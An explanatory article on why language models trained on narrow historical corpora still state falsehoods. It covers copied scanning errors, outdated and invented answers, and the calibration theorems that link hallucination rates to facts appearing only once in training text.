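# Why language models trained on a single narrow body of text still make factual errors

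## What a single-corpus model is and what counts as an error in it

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to everything that might come next in a stretch of text. The best-known models were trained on text gathered across the web. A single-corpus model is trained on one much smaller, deliberately restricted collection, its corpus, such as English printed before 1914 or the writings of one scientific field. In 2025 and 2026, several groups trained such models on historical text. Some wanted to study what people in a given period could have foreseen. Others needed a forecasting tool whose training text could not include the outcomes it forecasts, or a sample of how people wrote at the time.

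Models trained on a single corpus readily state falsehoods, even on subjects the corpus covers. This happens even though their builders choose the text and often clean it carefully. The errors have different causes, and telling them apart requires knowing how the text gets into the model. It also requires deciding what counts as a falsehood, which is hard when the text is a century old.

### From text to model

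Before training, software splits the corpus into tokens, the units the model reads and writes. Tokens come from a fixed list called the vocabulary, and most are common words or fragments of rarer ones. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens for TypewriterLM, their model of English from 1700 to 1913. In *TIMECAPSULE*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) built a new vocabulary for a model of Victorian text because modern ones break an old spelling like "connexion" into three pieces. The model in *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) learned Classical Chinese and used 27,850 single characters as tokens.

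The model consists of a large set of numbers, called parameters, and fixed rules that use them to turn a sequence of tokens into probabilities. Training changes only the parameters. After training, the model has no access to the corpus. What remains of any one book is spread across the parameters and mixed with what remains of every other book.

The useful size of a model depends on how much text there is to train it on. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) found that about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of computing power. Kocur (2026) relies on this finding in *Wieszcz-XIX*, which describes models trained on Polish from 1800 to 1918. The best annotated collection of nineteenth-century Polish has about a million words, enough for a model of a hundred thousand parameters. Kocur therefore gathered 3.1 billion words from library scans and trained a model of 349 million parameters, which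 is still tiny beside the general models of 2026.

Pretraining is the stage in which the model learns to predict the corpus. It receives a passage and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. The training procedure then looks up which token really came next and shifts all the parameters slightly, so that this token would have had a higher probability. It does this billions of times. The quantity that it drives down is the cross-entropy loss:

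L = −(1/N) · Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens, xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model gave that token, given the ones before it. A token with probability one half has a loss of one bit, and a token with probability one in a thousand has a loss of about ten. Liu reports a loss of 3.21 bits per character for Lüshi-1840 on text held back from training. Since 2 to the power 3.21 is about nine, the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among nine equally likely characters. Guessing uniformly at random over the whole vocabulary would give a loss of nearly 15 bits.

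This formula has no term for truth. The loss falls whenever the model gives a high probability to the text that comes next in the corpus, whether that is a sound observation, a superstition, a lie told by a character in a novel, or a page number. A model that gets better at pretraining gets better at resembling its corpus. It picks up much true information as a by-product, because a model that has learned the capital of France predicts the end of "the capital of France is" more accurately.

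Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. When Liu gave Lüshi-1840 the words "The fire-wheel carriage is", using a mid-nineteenth-century name for the train, the model continued "so named because it has the force of fire". Given a question, a base model may continue with an answer, more questions or a page of a sermon. To make the model respond to requests, its builders usually add instruction tuning, which is further training on pairs of requests and responses. Wilkowski (2026) explains in *Jak zbudować historyczny model językowy odporny na anachronizmy?* that a model without this stage responds to commands such as "paraphrase" or "translate into English" with more or less arbitrary phrases. Luo and colleagues tuned one version of TypewriterLM on 1,000 hand-checked pairs and another on 287,860. Instruction pairs also introduce errors of their own.

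### Adapted models and texts in the prompt

An adapted model can look much like a single-corpus model, but it was first trained on a wide range of text and only then on the narrow corpus. Langlais made MonadGPT this way in 2023, by tuning a modern model on early modern text. Liu declines to credit it with a cutoff (the date after which no text is meant to enter the corpus) because its parameters still contain later knowledge. Prompting a general model leaves its parameters unchanged. The user pastes in a document and asks the model to answer from it, or simply asks it to speak as a Victorian would. The prompt shapes one reply, and the model can still draw on everything else it has learned.

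Wilkowski's test question for a model of the world before 1914 is "What is a computer?" The right answer is a person who performs calculations. An adapted model might well add that the word once meant a person and now means a machine, which is true but reveals knowledge from after 1914. Grigorian and Yaghoobian report a similar anachronism from GPT-5.1, a general OpenAI model that described an airplane as "soaring high above the clouds" when they compared it with an 1875 model. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens argued in 2025 that neither prompting nor further training removes such anachronism.

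A general model can nevertheless predict old prose better than a single-corpus model. Grigorian and Yaghoobian measured perplexity, which is the loss re-expressed as a number of equally likely choices (the "nine" above), on Victorian text that their own model, TimeCapsule, had not seen. TimeCapsule, which was trained only on nineteenth-century text, scored 37.59. GPT-2, a small general model from 2019, scored 68.83, and Mistral-7B, a larger general model, had the lowest, and so best, score at 16.50. The comparison is rough because perplexity depends on how a model splits up text, and these three split it differently.

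A single-corpus model's claims have fewer possible sources than those of an adapted model, which was trained on web text before the narrow corpus. When an adapted model states a falsehood, the source may be the narrow corpus, the earlier web text, or some blend of the two, and a correct answer is just as hard to trace. With a single-corpus model, an investigator can, at least in principle, search the entire training text for the claim.

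### The models

The largest model of this kind that its makers know of is talkie-1930. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) announced its release in a base version and a chat version. Mr. Chatterbox, by Trip Venturella, is near the small end of the size range. In *Mr. Chatterbox is a (weak) Victorian-era ethically trained model*, Willison (2026) found it charming in tone but almost useless for answering questions. In the table, B stands for billion and M for million.

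| Model | Parameters | Corpus | Cutoff | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | 13B | 260B tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and case law | end of 1930 | Levine and colleagues |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24B | 54B tokens of English from 1700 onward, nearly all from books | 1913 | Luo and colleagues |
| Ranke-4B | 4B | 80B tokens of historical text | several, from 1913 to 1946 | Kocur |
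| GPT-1900 | 3.29B | English up to 1900 | 1900 | Luo and colleagues |
| TimeCapsule | 1.2B | 16B words, mostly British, from 1800 onward | 1875 | Grigorian and Yaghoobian |
| Lüshi-1840 | 983M | 1.28B characters of Classical Chinese | 1840 | Liu |
| Wieszcz-XIX (largest) | 349M | 6.7B tokens of Polish from 1800 onward | 1918 | Kocur |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 340M | 2.93B tokens from 28,035 British books, from 1837 onward | 1899 | Willison |

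The cutoff column gives each model's intended cutoff date, but the training data may include later text. According to the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, for instance, the standard GPT-1900 was trained on some text from after 1900, and its maker trained a separate version without it.

Lüshi-1840 and Wieszcz-XIX, both from October 2026, are the newest entries and extend the method beyond English. Levine and colleagues had hoped to release a successor to talkie in the summer of 2026, about as capable as GPT-3 (OpenAI's general model of 2020), but Liu's October survey of such models lists talkie-1930 but no successor. Bodleian Libraries' *BodleianLLM*, a twelve-month Oxford project begun in September 2026 to train an open model on the university's digitised collections, is still at the planning stage. Its organisers stress that these are vetted scholarly texts whose provenance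 and accuracy generations of curators and philologists have established. Such work can establish what an author wrote but not whether the author was right, so a model trained on a flawless edition of a mistaken book will still learn the book's mistakes.

### Three yardsticks for a false statement

A reader can judge a model's statement by whether it is true now, whether it was true at the corpus's date, or whether it is corpus-supported. "True at the corpus's date" means actually true then, whatever people believed. "Corpus-supported" means stated in the corpus or following from it, whether or not it is true. A statement can easily be right by one of these standards and wrong by another.

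| Statement by a model | True now | True at the corpus's date | Corpus-supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Light travels through the luminiferous aether" (corpus to 1905) | no | no | yes |
| "Herbert Hoover is President of the United States" (corpus to 1930) | no | yes | yes |
| A made-up date of birth for a real person | no | no | no |
| "Jacob Marley, a London man of business, died on Christmas Eve" (corpus to 1875) | no | no | only as a statement about a novel |

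The sample code for *GPT-1905*, a sibling of GPT-1900 trained on about 40 billion tokens of text, opens with the prompt "The luminiferous aether". Physicists of the time wrote extensively about this supposed medium for light waves, so a confident description of it matches the corpus and doesn't count as a model error, even though the physics was wrong. Corpus support is a permissive standard, because a large corpus also includes writing by doubters and can support both a claim and its denial.

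Hoover's case is the least troubling because the statement only needs a date. But a cutoff is only the latest date in the corpus, which may be far from the typical one. Most of the text behind TypewriterLM dates from between 1800 and 1900, so the corpus supports many answers to the question of who is prime minister, nearly all of them out of date by 1913. Lüshi-1840's cutoff is itself uncertain, because Liu aimed for 1840 but found that the model's coverage of events thins out from about 1820.

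An invention is a specific false answer that nothing in the corpus supports, such as a made-up birthday. Many writers call it a hallucination or a confabulation. *Вінтажний чат-бот*, a Ukrainian press report from highload.tech, gives a likely example from the model talkie. The model correctly described the Nazis as an antisemitic, authoritarian party in Germany, but named their leader as Hermann Josef von Hitler, born in 1870. Adolf Hitler was born in 1889. Confirming that talkie invented this answer would require a search of all 260 billion tokens in the corpus, since a 1920s newspaper might have garbled the name in the same way. The report describes no such search. A made-up answer can also be right by luck. A model that picks a day of the year at random will match a person's birthday about once in 365 tries, and its answer is then true whatever date it is checked against, but the corpus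 still doesn't support it.

The corpus includes *A Christmas Carol*, but Dickens did not present Marley's death as a real event. The corpus therefore supports "in Dickens's story, Marley died on Christmas Eve", but a model that leaves out "in Dickens's story" makes an unsupported statement. This distinction matters for historical collections. Fiction, poetry and drama make up about 16 percent of the documents in TimeCapsule's corpus, and the pretraining loss is calculated the same way for a line of dialogue as for a line of a parliamentary report.

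The phrase "following from it" should be read loosely enough to include simple inferences. If one book gives a person's birth as 1840 and another says they died at sixty, the corpus supports a death in 1900 or 1901, although no page states it. Support is judged against everything actually in the corpus, including later text that slipped in by mistake (temporal leakage) and text the model never reached in training. Grigorian and Yaghoobian stopped training halfway through a single pass over their training text, so some facts in TimeCapsule's corpus could not have affected the model's parameters.

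Whether the corpus supports a false statement is the best clue to the error's cause. If the corpus supports the statement, the error probably came from the text; otherwise, it probably arose during training or generation.

### Outdated answers and answers that were never right

*The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) directly studies the difference between the Hoover answer and the von Hitler answer. It treats a fact as a question whose right answer changes over time. A fact has drifted for a given model when the right answer at the model's training cutoff differs from the right answer now. The paper takes 1,342 such facts from the public database Wikidata, covering heads of government, team coaches, chairs of organisations and company owners, with the exact dates each holder started and left. It tests general models on 3,511 questions about these facts and checks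 each answer against the list of holders.

Elbadry and colleagues give examples of distinct kinds of wrong answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose training text ends in September 2022. Asked for the governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, the model gave Wolf, who held the post at the cutoff but had since left. Asked for the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, it gave Tuchel. They call this stale recall, although Tuchel was already the wrong answer at the cutoff, having left the club in December 2020. Asked for the coach of the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva in 2026, the model gave Bilić, who is not on the club's list of coaches, an error they call confabulation.

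All these answers read alike. Elbadry and colleagues found that the internal process that retrieves a name ran almost identically for stale recall and for confabulation (correlations above 0.81 in all six models they tested), and they take this to explain why a model's confidence does not separate the two. But they also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, that could often tell them apart. Given one stale answer and one confabulated answer, it ranked them correctly between 89 and 99 percent of the time, depending on the model. The six were general models with cutoffs from 2022 to 2024, and it is an open question whether the same difference in activations exists in a model whose training text stops at 1913.

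Their definition of confabulation also differs slightly from the definition of invention above. They count a name as confabulated if it is absent from a list of officeholders, but such a name can still have a basis in the training text. If the Bilić in question is Slaven Bilić, he coached a club called Lokomotiv, in Moscow, in 2012 and 2013. The model may have produced an answer that was never correct by confusing two clubs with similar names.

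This distinction matters in practice because people use a historical model to get outdated answers. An answer that was never right misinforms them about the past as well as the present, and they can't tell from the old-fashioned prose that it is wrong.

### TimeCapsule and the hypertrophied lung

Grigorian and Yaghoobian argue that "error" is not the best name for some false output. They gave the model TimeCapsule words for things that came after its 1875 cutoff. For "internet", it produced a phrase about the sea, which "is its great enemy". For "airplane", it described something built in England and "quite useless in open air". For "computer", it produced "the right lung is enlarged and hypertrophied infiltrated with pus", which they summarize as the model describing a computer as a "hypertrophied lung".

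They argue that the model's parameters contain only patterns from text of 1800 to 1875. When a prompt uses a word whose modern sense is missing from that text, the model must continue from those patterns, so its output reflects connections in the period's writing. Some of these connections may be too diffuse for a person to notice by reading one book after another. They propose that the lung appeared through a chain of associations from "computer" to calculation, then to statistics, to the vital statistics of insurers and doctors, and finally to lungs and disease. They therefore see the output as a reading of the Victorian archive and think that training it away would destroy evidence.

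This view has some merit, because a model's associations do come from its corpus and researchers can measure them. The same paper places the word "time" on a scale from "nature" to "factory" and finds it much nearer the factory end in TimeCapsule (14.15) than in BERT, a modern language model (6.67). Scores from two differently built models are hardly comparable, though. Grigorian and Yaghoobian also limit the claim, writing that hallucinations call for caution and that the model is not a proxy for Victorian consciousness.

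The lung output is weak evidence that a model can work out an unfamiliar term from old materials, however, because Grigorian and Yaghoobian do not print the prompt that produced it. TimeCapsule is a base model that continues text, and its corpus includes 10,121 medical documents. The clause reads like part of a post-mortem report and does not mention computers. If the model had drifted into medical prose, the output would make no claim about computers and so would contain neither an error nor an analogy. The link from calculation to lungs is an interpretation added afterwards. A fair test would run the same prompt several hundred times, do the same with a meaningless word in place of "computer", and compare how often lungs appear. If they appeared only after "computer", the association would be real. Liu's fire-wheel carriage is a more convincing example because the prompt is printed and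 the step from "fire-wheel" to "force of fire" is visible in the output, although it is one of only two examples that Liu chose from fourteen for illustration.

Grigorian and Yaghoobian treat the output as an answer to the question of what a computer is. Read that way, it is false now and was false in 1875, when the word already meant a person who calculates, the meaning Wilkowski wants from a historical model. It is also very unlikely that any text in the corpus identifies a computer with a diseased lung, so the output is an invention by the definition used here. Only the electronic sense of the word came after the model's cutoff, so the model missed an answer that existed in its period.

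Both descriptions can be true. A teacher can learn about a textbook from a pupil's wrong answer, but the answer is still wrong. Readers can interpret a false statement this way only if they already know it is false, as everybody does with the computer and the lung. Another output in the same paper is harder to judge. Asked to continue a sentence about life in a country parish, TimeCapsule quoted "A Treatise on Practical Agriculture" by a Dr. D'Arblay and then some remarks by a Mr. James Smith, M.P. One of the two English scholars who judged the passage thought it was authentic because it was so boring. Grigorian and Yaghoobian do not discuss whether the treatise exists. The two scholars also mistook genuine Victorian excerpts for machine output in 45 percent of their judgments, so familiarity with the period's prose is little help in spotting a fabrication.

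### Errors copied from the corpus

The parish passage contained stray asterisks, which Grigorian and Yaghoobian attribute to footnote marks or scanning noise in the training text. The simplest way for a model to go wrong is to learn a mistake that recurs in its corpus, because pretraining rewards it for predicting that mistake. Luo and colleagues point out that an earlier release of TimeCapsule produced the words "Digitized by Google" in text that should have sounded like nineteenth-century London. Wilkowski traces the phrase to pages in the corpus that still carried the scanning label.

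Copied errors can be harder to notice. Liu's source texts were in simplified Chinese characters, and automatic conversion to the traditional script replaced the character for "says" with the one for "cloud" about 14,000 times after the words for poem, document and commentary. Lüshi-1840 makes the same substitution. In Kocur's corpus, the optical character recognition (OCR) that converted page images into text misread the year 1289 in an encyclopedia as 1989. A model that repeated this date would be reproducing its training text accurately.

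A mistake that appears once among a thousand correct instances barely changes the model's parameters, but one that appears thousands of times in the same context becomes the most probable continuation, and the training data include no other source to correct it. The model learns false beliefs and prejudices the same way it learns misprints. Kocur warns that the Polish models reproduce antisemitic statements from the period press.

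In each of these cases, the corpus supports the false statement, or at least its wording, and a patient reader could find the page and correct it. Proofreading would not prevent an invented date of birth, because no page contains it.

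## Why rare facts produce false statements even from an error-free text

A model trained on text without a single mistake can still invent dates of birth. Kalai and Vempala (2024) first proved this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Their proof covers facts that follow no pattern, and it ties the rate of invention to the share of those facts that appear only once in the training text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derived the result from a more general theorem and extended it to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know".

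The argument assumes that the training text contains only valid statements. Producing valid statements is at least as hard as telling them apart from false ones, and for some facts, such as birthdays, a reader can identify the true version only after seeing it stated. Pretraining also pushes a model towards calibration, which means that its probabilities match how often things appear in text. Some of what appears in fresh text is new, so a calibrated model has to give some probability to statements outside its corpus, and most of those are false.

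### From producing statements to recognising them

Kalai and colleagues start with a set of plausible statements, which excludes gibberish, and divide it into valid statements, V, and errors, E. The training text follows a probability distribution, p, which gives errors zero probability. The model has its own distribution, p̂, and its error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to E.

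They then define a classification task, "Is-It-Valid". Half of its statements come from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can act as a classifier here. One computes the probability the model gives to a statement and labels the statement valid if that probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The share of wrong labels is err_iiv. The theorem links the two rates:

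err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, so |V|/|E| is small when there are many more errors than valid statements. The last symbol, δ, measures the model's calibration at the threshold 1/|E|. Let A be the set of statements to which the model gives a probability above this threshold. Then δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|, the gap between how often the model produces statements from A and how often the text contains them.

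Suppose the corpus never mentions a person's birthday, and a model spreads its probability evenly over 365 days. One date is valid and the other 364 are errors. Each date gets probability 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all, including the true one. The true date makes up half of the classification task, so the classifier's error rate, err_iiv, is 1/2. No statement is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives a lower bound of 1 − 1/364, or 0.9973, on the model's error rate. The actual rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 0.9973.

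The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. A false statement that the classifier accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the task, but the model produces it with a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. Now suppose the classifier rejects some true statements, and that these make up 30 percent of the text. If δ is zero, the model must also give 30 percent of its probability to statements below the threshold. Each valid statement below the threshold receives at most 1/|E|, so together they receive at most |V|/|E|, and the rest of the 30 percent must go to errors.

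The proof does not depend on the model's architecture or on its producing text one word at a time. The theorem also implies that the known statistical causes of misclassification lead to false statements in generated text. These causes include data with no pattern to learn and a model too weak to represent a pattern that exists, which matters for tasks such as counting letters.

### Why cross-entropy keeps δ small

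A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days when she forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain. The condition on δ is looser than calibration because it compares the model with the text at only one threshold. A model can meet it without having learned anything, by giving every statement the same probability.

Suppose a model gives 70 percent of its probability to the set A, while only 60 percent of the text lies there, so that δ is 0.10. Multiply the model's probability for every statement in A by a factor s, then rescale everything so that the total is one again. With natural logarithms, the average cross-entropy loss becomes:

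L(s) = L(1) − p(A)·ln s + ln(1 − p̂(A) + s·p̂(A))

The slope of this curve at s = 1 is p̂(A) − p(A), here 0.10. Because the slope is positive, making s slightly smaller than 1 would reduce the loss, so training that had reached a minimum would already have made this adjustment. In general, δ is the size of the slope, so it is zero at any minimum, provided the model is flexible enough to reproduce the rescaling. Kalai and colleagues conclude that the pretraining objective naturally leads to calibration, and with it error.

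Kalai and Vempala cite OpenAI's calibration chart for GPT-4, which shows that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that the later version, after reinforcement learning, was much less so. However, calibration is easier when choosing among four printed options than when producing free text, and Kalai and Vempala note that the chart measures something other than the calibration in their theorem. Anyone who has both the corpus and the model, as the builders of historical models do, could check that calibration directly by comparing the share of corpus statements above the threshold with the share of the model's outputs above it.

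### Counting the facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues apply the theorem to birthdays by assuming that each question has one right answer, chosen at random from the possible answers and independently of the others. If a person is absent from the corpus, their birthday cannot influence training. It could just as well be drawn after training ends, so no classifier can do better than chance on it. For these questions, the classifier's error rate, err_iiv, is 1/2. The theorem doubles this rate, which gives 1, so the lower bound on the language model's error rate depends on the share of questions whose answers are missing from the corpus.

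Alan Turing found a way to estimate the missing mass, which is how often a new example from the same source as the corpus would contain a fact the corpus lacks. I. J. Good published the method in 1953. If you remove a random example from the corpus, its fact will be missing from the rest exactly when it occurred only once. So the share of examples whose fact occurs once, called the singleton rate, estimates the missing mass.

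The singleton rate is sr = |S|/N, where S is the set of questions that the training data answer exactly once and N is the number of training examples. Suppose a corpus states birthdays ten times, six times for Queen Victoria, twice for Darwin and once each for two obscure clergymen. The singleton rate is 2/10, or 0.20, even though half of the people are singletons, because N is the number of statements rather than the number of people.

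With a probability of at least 99 percent, any procedure that turns N examples into a model satisfies:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the number of wrong answers to a single question, or the smallest such number if questions differ. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know". The term with √N allows for an unlucky sample. For birthdays |E| is 364. With a singleton rate of 0.20 and δ = 0, the floor depends heavily on the number of examples:

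| Training examples (N) | 2/364 | (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Floor on the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.18 |
| 1 million | 0.005 | 0.118 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.903 | −0.71, so no guarantee |

Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated procedure that memorises every birthday in the data, including those that occur once, and guesses a date at random for everyone else. At 100 million examples its error rate is at most about 0.20, so the theorem's lower bound of 0.18 could not be much higher.

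That procedure makes no mistakes about the obscure clergymen. All its errors are about people the data never mention. The singletons matter only because their number indicates how many such people there are. A real model may also get the clergymen wrong because it failed to learn or recall the facts about them, but the theorem does not depend on such failures.

### Very small corpora

The floor in the birthday example reaches zero at about 330,000 examples. Below about 8,000 it is negative even if every fact in the corpus appears only once. N is the number of statements of the relevant kind, not tokens, so it may be tiny even for a corpus of billions of tokens. If a collection of Victorian newspapers gives the launch dates of 5,000 ships, once each, the theorem does not imply that the model must make any errors about launch dates.

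The penalty of 0.903 at 10,000 examples comes mostly from generous rounding in the proof, so it is not a reason to trust a small corpus. At that size, Turing's estimate lies within 0.06 of the true missing mass 99 percent of the time. With a singleton rate of 0.20, between 14 and 26 percent of new questions would therefore concern people absent from the corpus, and a model that guessed their birthdays would be wrong nearly every time.

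Kalai and Vempala's earlier theorem concerns statements that a model makes without being asked a question. At the same 99 percent confidence, it subtracts only 7/√N from the singleton rate for the sample size, but it also subtracts 300 times the ratio of true statements to possible false ones. For birthdays that second term is 300/364, or 0.82, which removes the guarantee of errors at any corpus size if the singleton rate is 0.20. Their preferred example is a statement of who ate what, where, when and why, which has so many more false versions than true ones that the ratio is close to zero. With 10,000 such statements and a singleton rate of 0.20, a calibrated model would have an error rate of at least about 0.13. Whether a small corpus guarantees errors therefore depends on the kind of fact and the theorem applied.

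### Valid statements and typical questions

Assuming an error-free text makes the argument stronger, because a real corpus adds copied mistakes to the errors the theorem already predicts. The assumption can also fit historical models, because the original framework has no independent notion of truth, as Das and Srivastava (2026) point out in *Innovation*. A "fact" is anything that the source of the training text might state. Old sentences about the luminiferous aether therefore count as valid, and the theorem concerns only what the model adds to them.

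However, "the source" includes more than the corpus. Under the theorem, a lucky guess at a clergyman's birthday counts as valid even if the only newspaper that printed the date was never scanned.

A more doubtful assumption is that users' questions resemble the training examples. Kalai and colleagues expect even higher error rates when they don't, which seems right for a user who asks a model of 1930 about people who were then obscure. But a user who asks only about Queen Victoria and Darwin will see far fewer errors than the singleton rate suggests, because the floor is an average over questions asked in the same proportions as the text.

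### Models that make no such errors

Kalai and colleagues describe a lookup table that avoids false statements by answering only from a database and a calculator and outputting "I don't know" for everything else. In the birthday example, it would give correct answers to the 80 percent of questions that the corpus covers and output "I don't know" for the other 20 percent. If the text itself always gives a date, the table puts all its probability on responses above the threshold, but only 80 percent of the text's responses are above it. The table's δ is therefore 0.20, which cancels the singleton rate and leaves no positive lower bound on the error rate.

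A model that only repeats statements from its corpus also avoids errors. Like the table, it gives no probability to true statements that it has not seen. The cross-entropy loss on such a statement is infinite. Both models are possible, but ordinary pretraining leads away from them because it is judged by its loss on new text. Later training can lead back to them, which is why Kalai and colleagues call hallucination inevitable only for base models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about this work, Vempala said that later training could in principle reduce the rate to zero, although tests that reward guessing work against this.

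Giving up calibration does not by itself prevent errors. If a model is certain that an unfamiliar clergyman was born on 7 March, its δ for that question is 1, so the theorem sets no minimum error rate, but the model is almost certainly wrong.

Das and Srivastava turned this observation into a theorem. They say that a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. They drop the calibration requirement but still assume that facts are rare among possible statements and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be one. If the model spreads its probability widely over unseen statements, most of it goes to falsehoods, because most of those statements are false. If the model concentrates on a few, it has no way to pick the true ones. Suppose the number of facts is at most a millionth of the number of unseen statements. Then, with 99 percent probability,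 at least 99.99 percent of whatever the model gives to unseen statements goes to false ones. More training text does not change this proportion. Within this framework, a model can be safe from this error only if it never says anything new, which limits its breadth.

The result is less alarming given that Das and Srivastava allow a statement to be any string of words, which means a new paraphrase of a well-known fact could count as unseen. Models paraphrase constantly, and their paraphrases are far more likely to be true than a random unseen string. The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely is therefore reasonable for birthdays but not for most of what a model writes.

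### Testing the relationship

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how singleton rate, calibration and false statements vary together. ("Monofact" is Kalai and Vempala's word for a fact that appears once.) They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each training example was a fact from IMDb, a film database, with six parts: actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. They drew 10,000 examples with replacement for each model and varied how unevenly facts repeated to set the singleton rate anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. Each model then generated 10,000 statements.

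The share of false statements rose roughly in a straight line, from about 0 percent when no fact was a singleton to about 50 percent when every fact was. This fits the theorem, which subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate, because miscalibration rose too. It doesn't fit the popular summary of the theorem, which leaves out miscalibration and says that a model must err at least as often as its singleton rate. Miao and Kearns tried to treat the inequality as an exact formula but gave up because the coefficients varied too much between models and datasets.

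The design also confounds the share of singletons with the number of different facts. A sample of 10,000 with no singletons contains at most 5,000 different facts, because each appears at least twice, while a sample made up entirely of singletons contains 10,000. A bigram model makes false statements by splicing films together, and more different facts give it more films to splice. Some of the increase may therefore come from variety rather than from singletons themselves.

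Next, Miao and Kearns changed the model's calibration while keeping the singleton rate fixed. They counted some training examples twice, which made the model overconfident about those facts. In some cases, repeating 312 examples, about 6 percent of the data, halved the rate of false statements. When they repeated every example, the effect disappeared, because doubling all the counts leaves a bigram model's probabilities unchanged.

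They also fine-tuned four neural models, two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2, on 10,000 synthetic biographies with singleton rates from 15.5 to 99.8 percent. Each biography had seven attributes, including a date of birth, a home town and an employer. Lower singleton rates again went with fewer false statements and faster learning. They trained the smallest model, T5-Small, at a singleton rate of about 28 percent and repeated 5 percent of the examples ten times towards the end of training. False statements fell by roughly 40 percent, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. Without the repetition, accuracy kept improving slowly, but false statements remained more common.

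We can probably infer little about historical models from the 40 percent figure. GPT-2 is closer to them in design because it also produces text strictly from left to right, and in GPT-2 late repetition increased false statements. Early repetition reduced them, but only by 8 to 10 percent. All four models had also learned from other text before the experiment, so they were adapted models. The reduction also has a drawback, because a model that is overconfident about a few facts tends to keep repeating them. Miao and Kearns warn of this bias and of possible harm to generalisation. Kalai and Vempala reviewed their work, which appeared in a journal in February 2026, so outside replication would be useful. Das and Srivastava have since repeated the bigram-style experiment and found that the share of statements absent from the training data exactly matched the share of false ones, as one would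 expect from models that cannot work out a true fact they have not read.

### Facts that follow patterns

Many facts are less arbitrary than birthdays. Kalai and Vempala contrast arbitrary facts with systematic ones, such as the fact that 17 is less than 252,395. A model can learn the rule behind such comparisons from other examples, so there is no statistical reason for it to fail on new ones. They also note that their lunch example weakens if people have regular habits. A model could learn that a certain man eats soup at his club on Fridays and be right about a Friday that its training text never mentioned.

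Partial information can still leave a high error rate. Suppose a letter in the corpus reveals that a child was born in June but not on which day. The number of wrong dates falls from 364 to 29, but a guess is still wrong 29 times out of 30. When a question has only one wrong answer, such as whether a certain clergyman ever married, the term 2/|E| equals 2 and the singleton theorem guarantees no minimum error rate, though a model that guesses at random will still be wrong half the time.

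Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, replace the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely. They observe that under this assumption a model could almost never state a new truth, so scientific discovery would be practically impossible. They instead assume a frontier of candidate statements, each with a probability between α and β of being true. The expected ratio of true to false statements that a model draws from this frontier then lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every candidate has an even chance of being true, the model is expected to produce one falsehood for each discovery. For a random birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being correct, the same formula gives 364 falsehoods per truth.

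They tested this by fine-tuning two open general models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. They controlled how many training examples came from a chemical system (a set of elements such as iron and oxygen) that appeared only once, then asked the models for materials that entered a public database after the models' cutoffs. Correct answers rose steadily with the singleton rate. They rose even when the researchers held the number of different chemical systems constant, a control that Miao and Kearns's film experiment lacked. On unseen materials from the same period as the training data, false formulas increased along with correct ones.

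This corrects the original theory more than it rebuts it. A high singleton rate shows that the source can produce statements the corpus doesn't contain, and a model can fill that gap with true statements where patterns exist. People who want a historical model to anticipate later discoveries are relying on such patterns, but the same model has no pattern to use when asked for a minor chemist's date of birth. The experiment tests the birthday theorem only indirectly, because chemical systems are categories rather than single facts.

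### Repeating a small corpus

Builders of single-corpus models can't get newly written text from a past period such as 1850, so they have a reason to train on the same text more than once. Each full pass through the training text is called an epoch. Under the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, TypewriterLM, with 7.24 billion parameters, would need about 145 billion tokens, more than two and a half times the size of its corpus.

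Training for more epochs doesn't change the singleton rate or supply birthdays missing from the text. N is the number of separate examples from the source, so an obituary read three times still counts once. The theorem holds for any procedure that starts from the N examples, however many times it goes over them.

δ can change. The argument that training keeps δ small is about the average loss over everything the source might produce, including new text. During the first epoch, every passage is new to the model, so training reduces something close to that average. In later epochs, training reduces the loss on a fixed set of passages, and a model that only repeated those passages would have the lowest possible loss on them.

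*FictionalQA* (2025) reviews earlier work showing that repeating examples reliably increases how much text a model memorises word for word, especially in larger models. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a seven-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on worked solutions memorised its examples almost perfectly after 16 epochs, whether there were 200 of them or 3,200. Its loss approached zero on the training examples but rose substantially on held-out ones. Such fine-tuning datasets are far smaller than those used in pretraining. For pretraining, *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Muennighoff and colleagues that the value of repetition falls sharply after about four epochs and is practically gone after 16.

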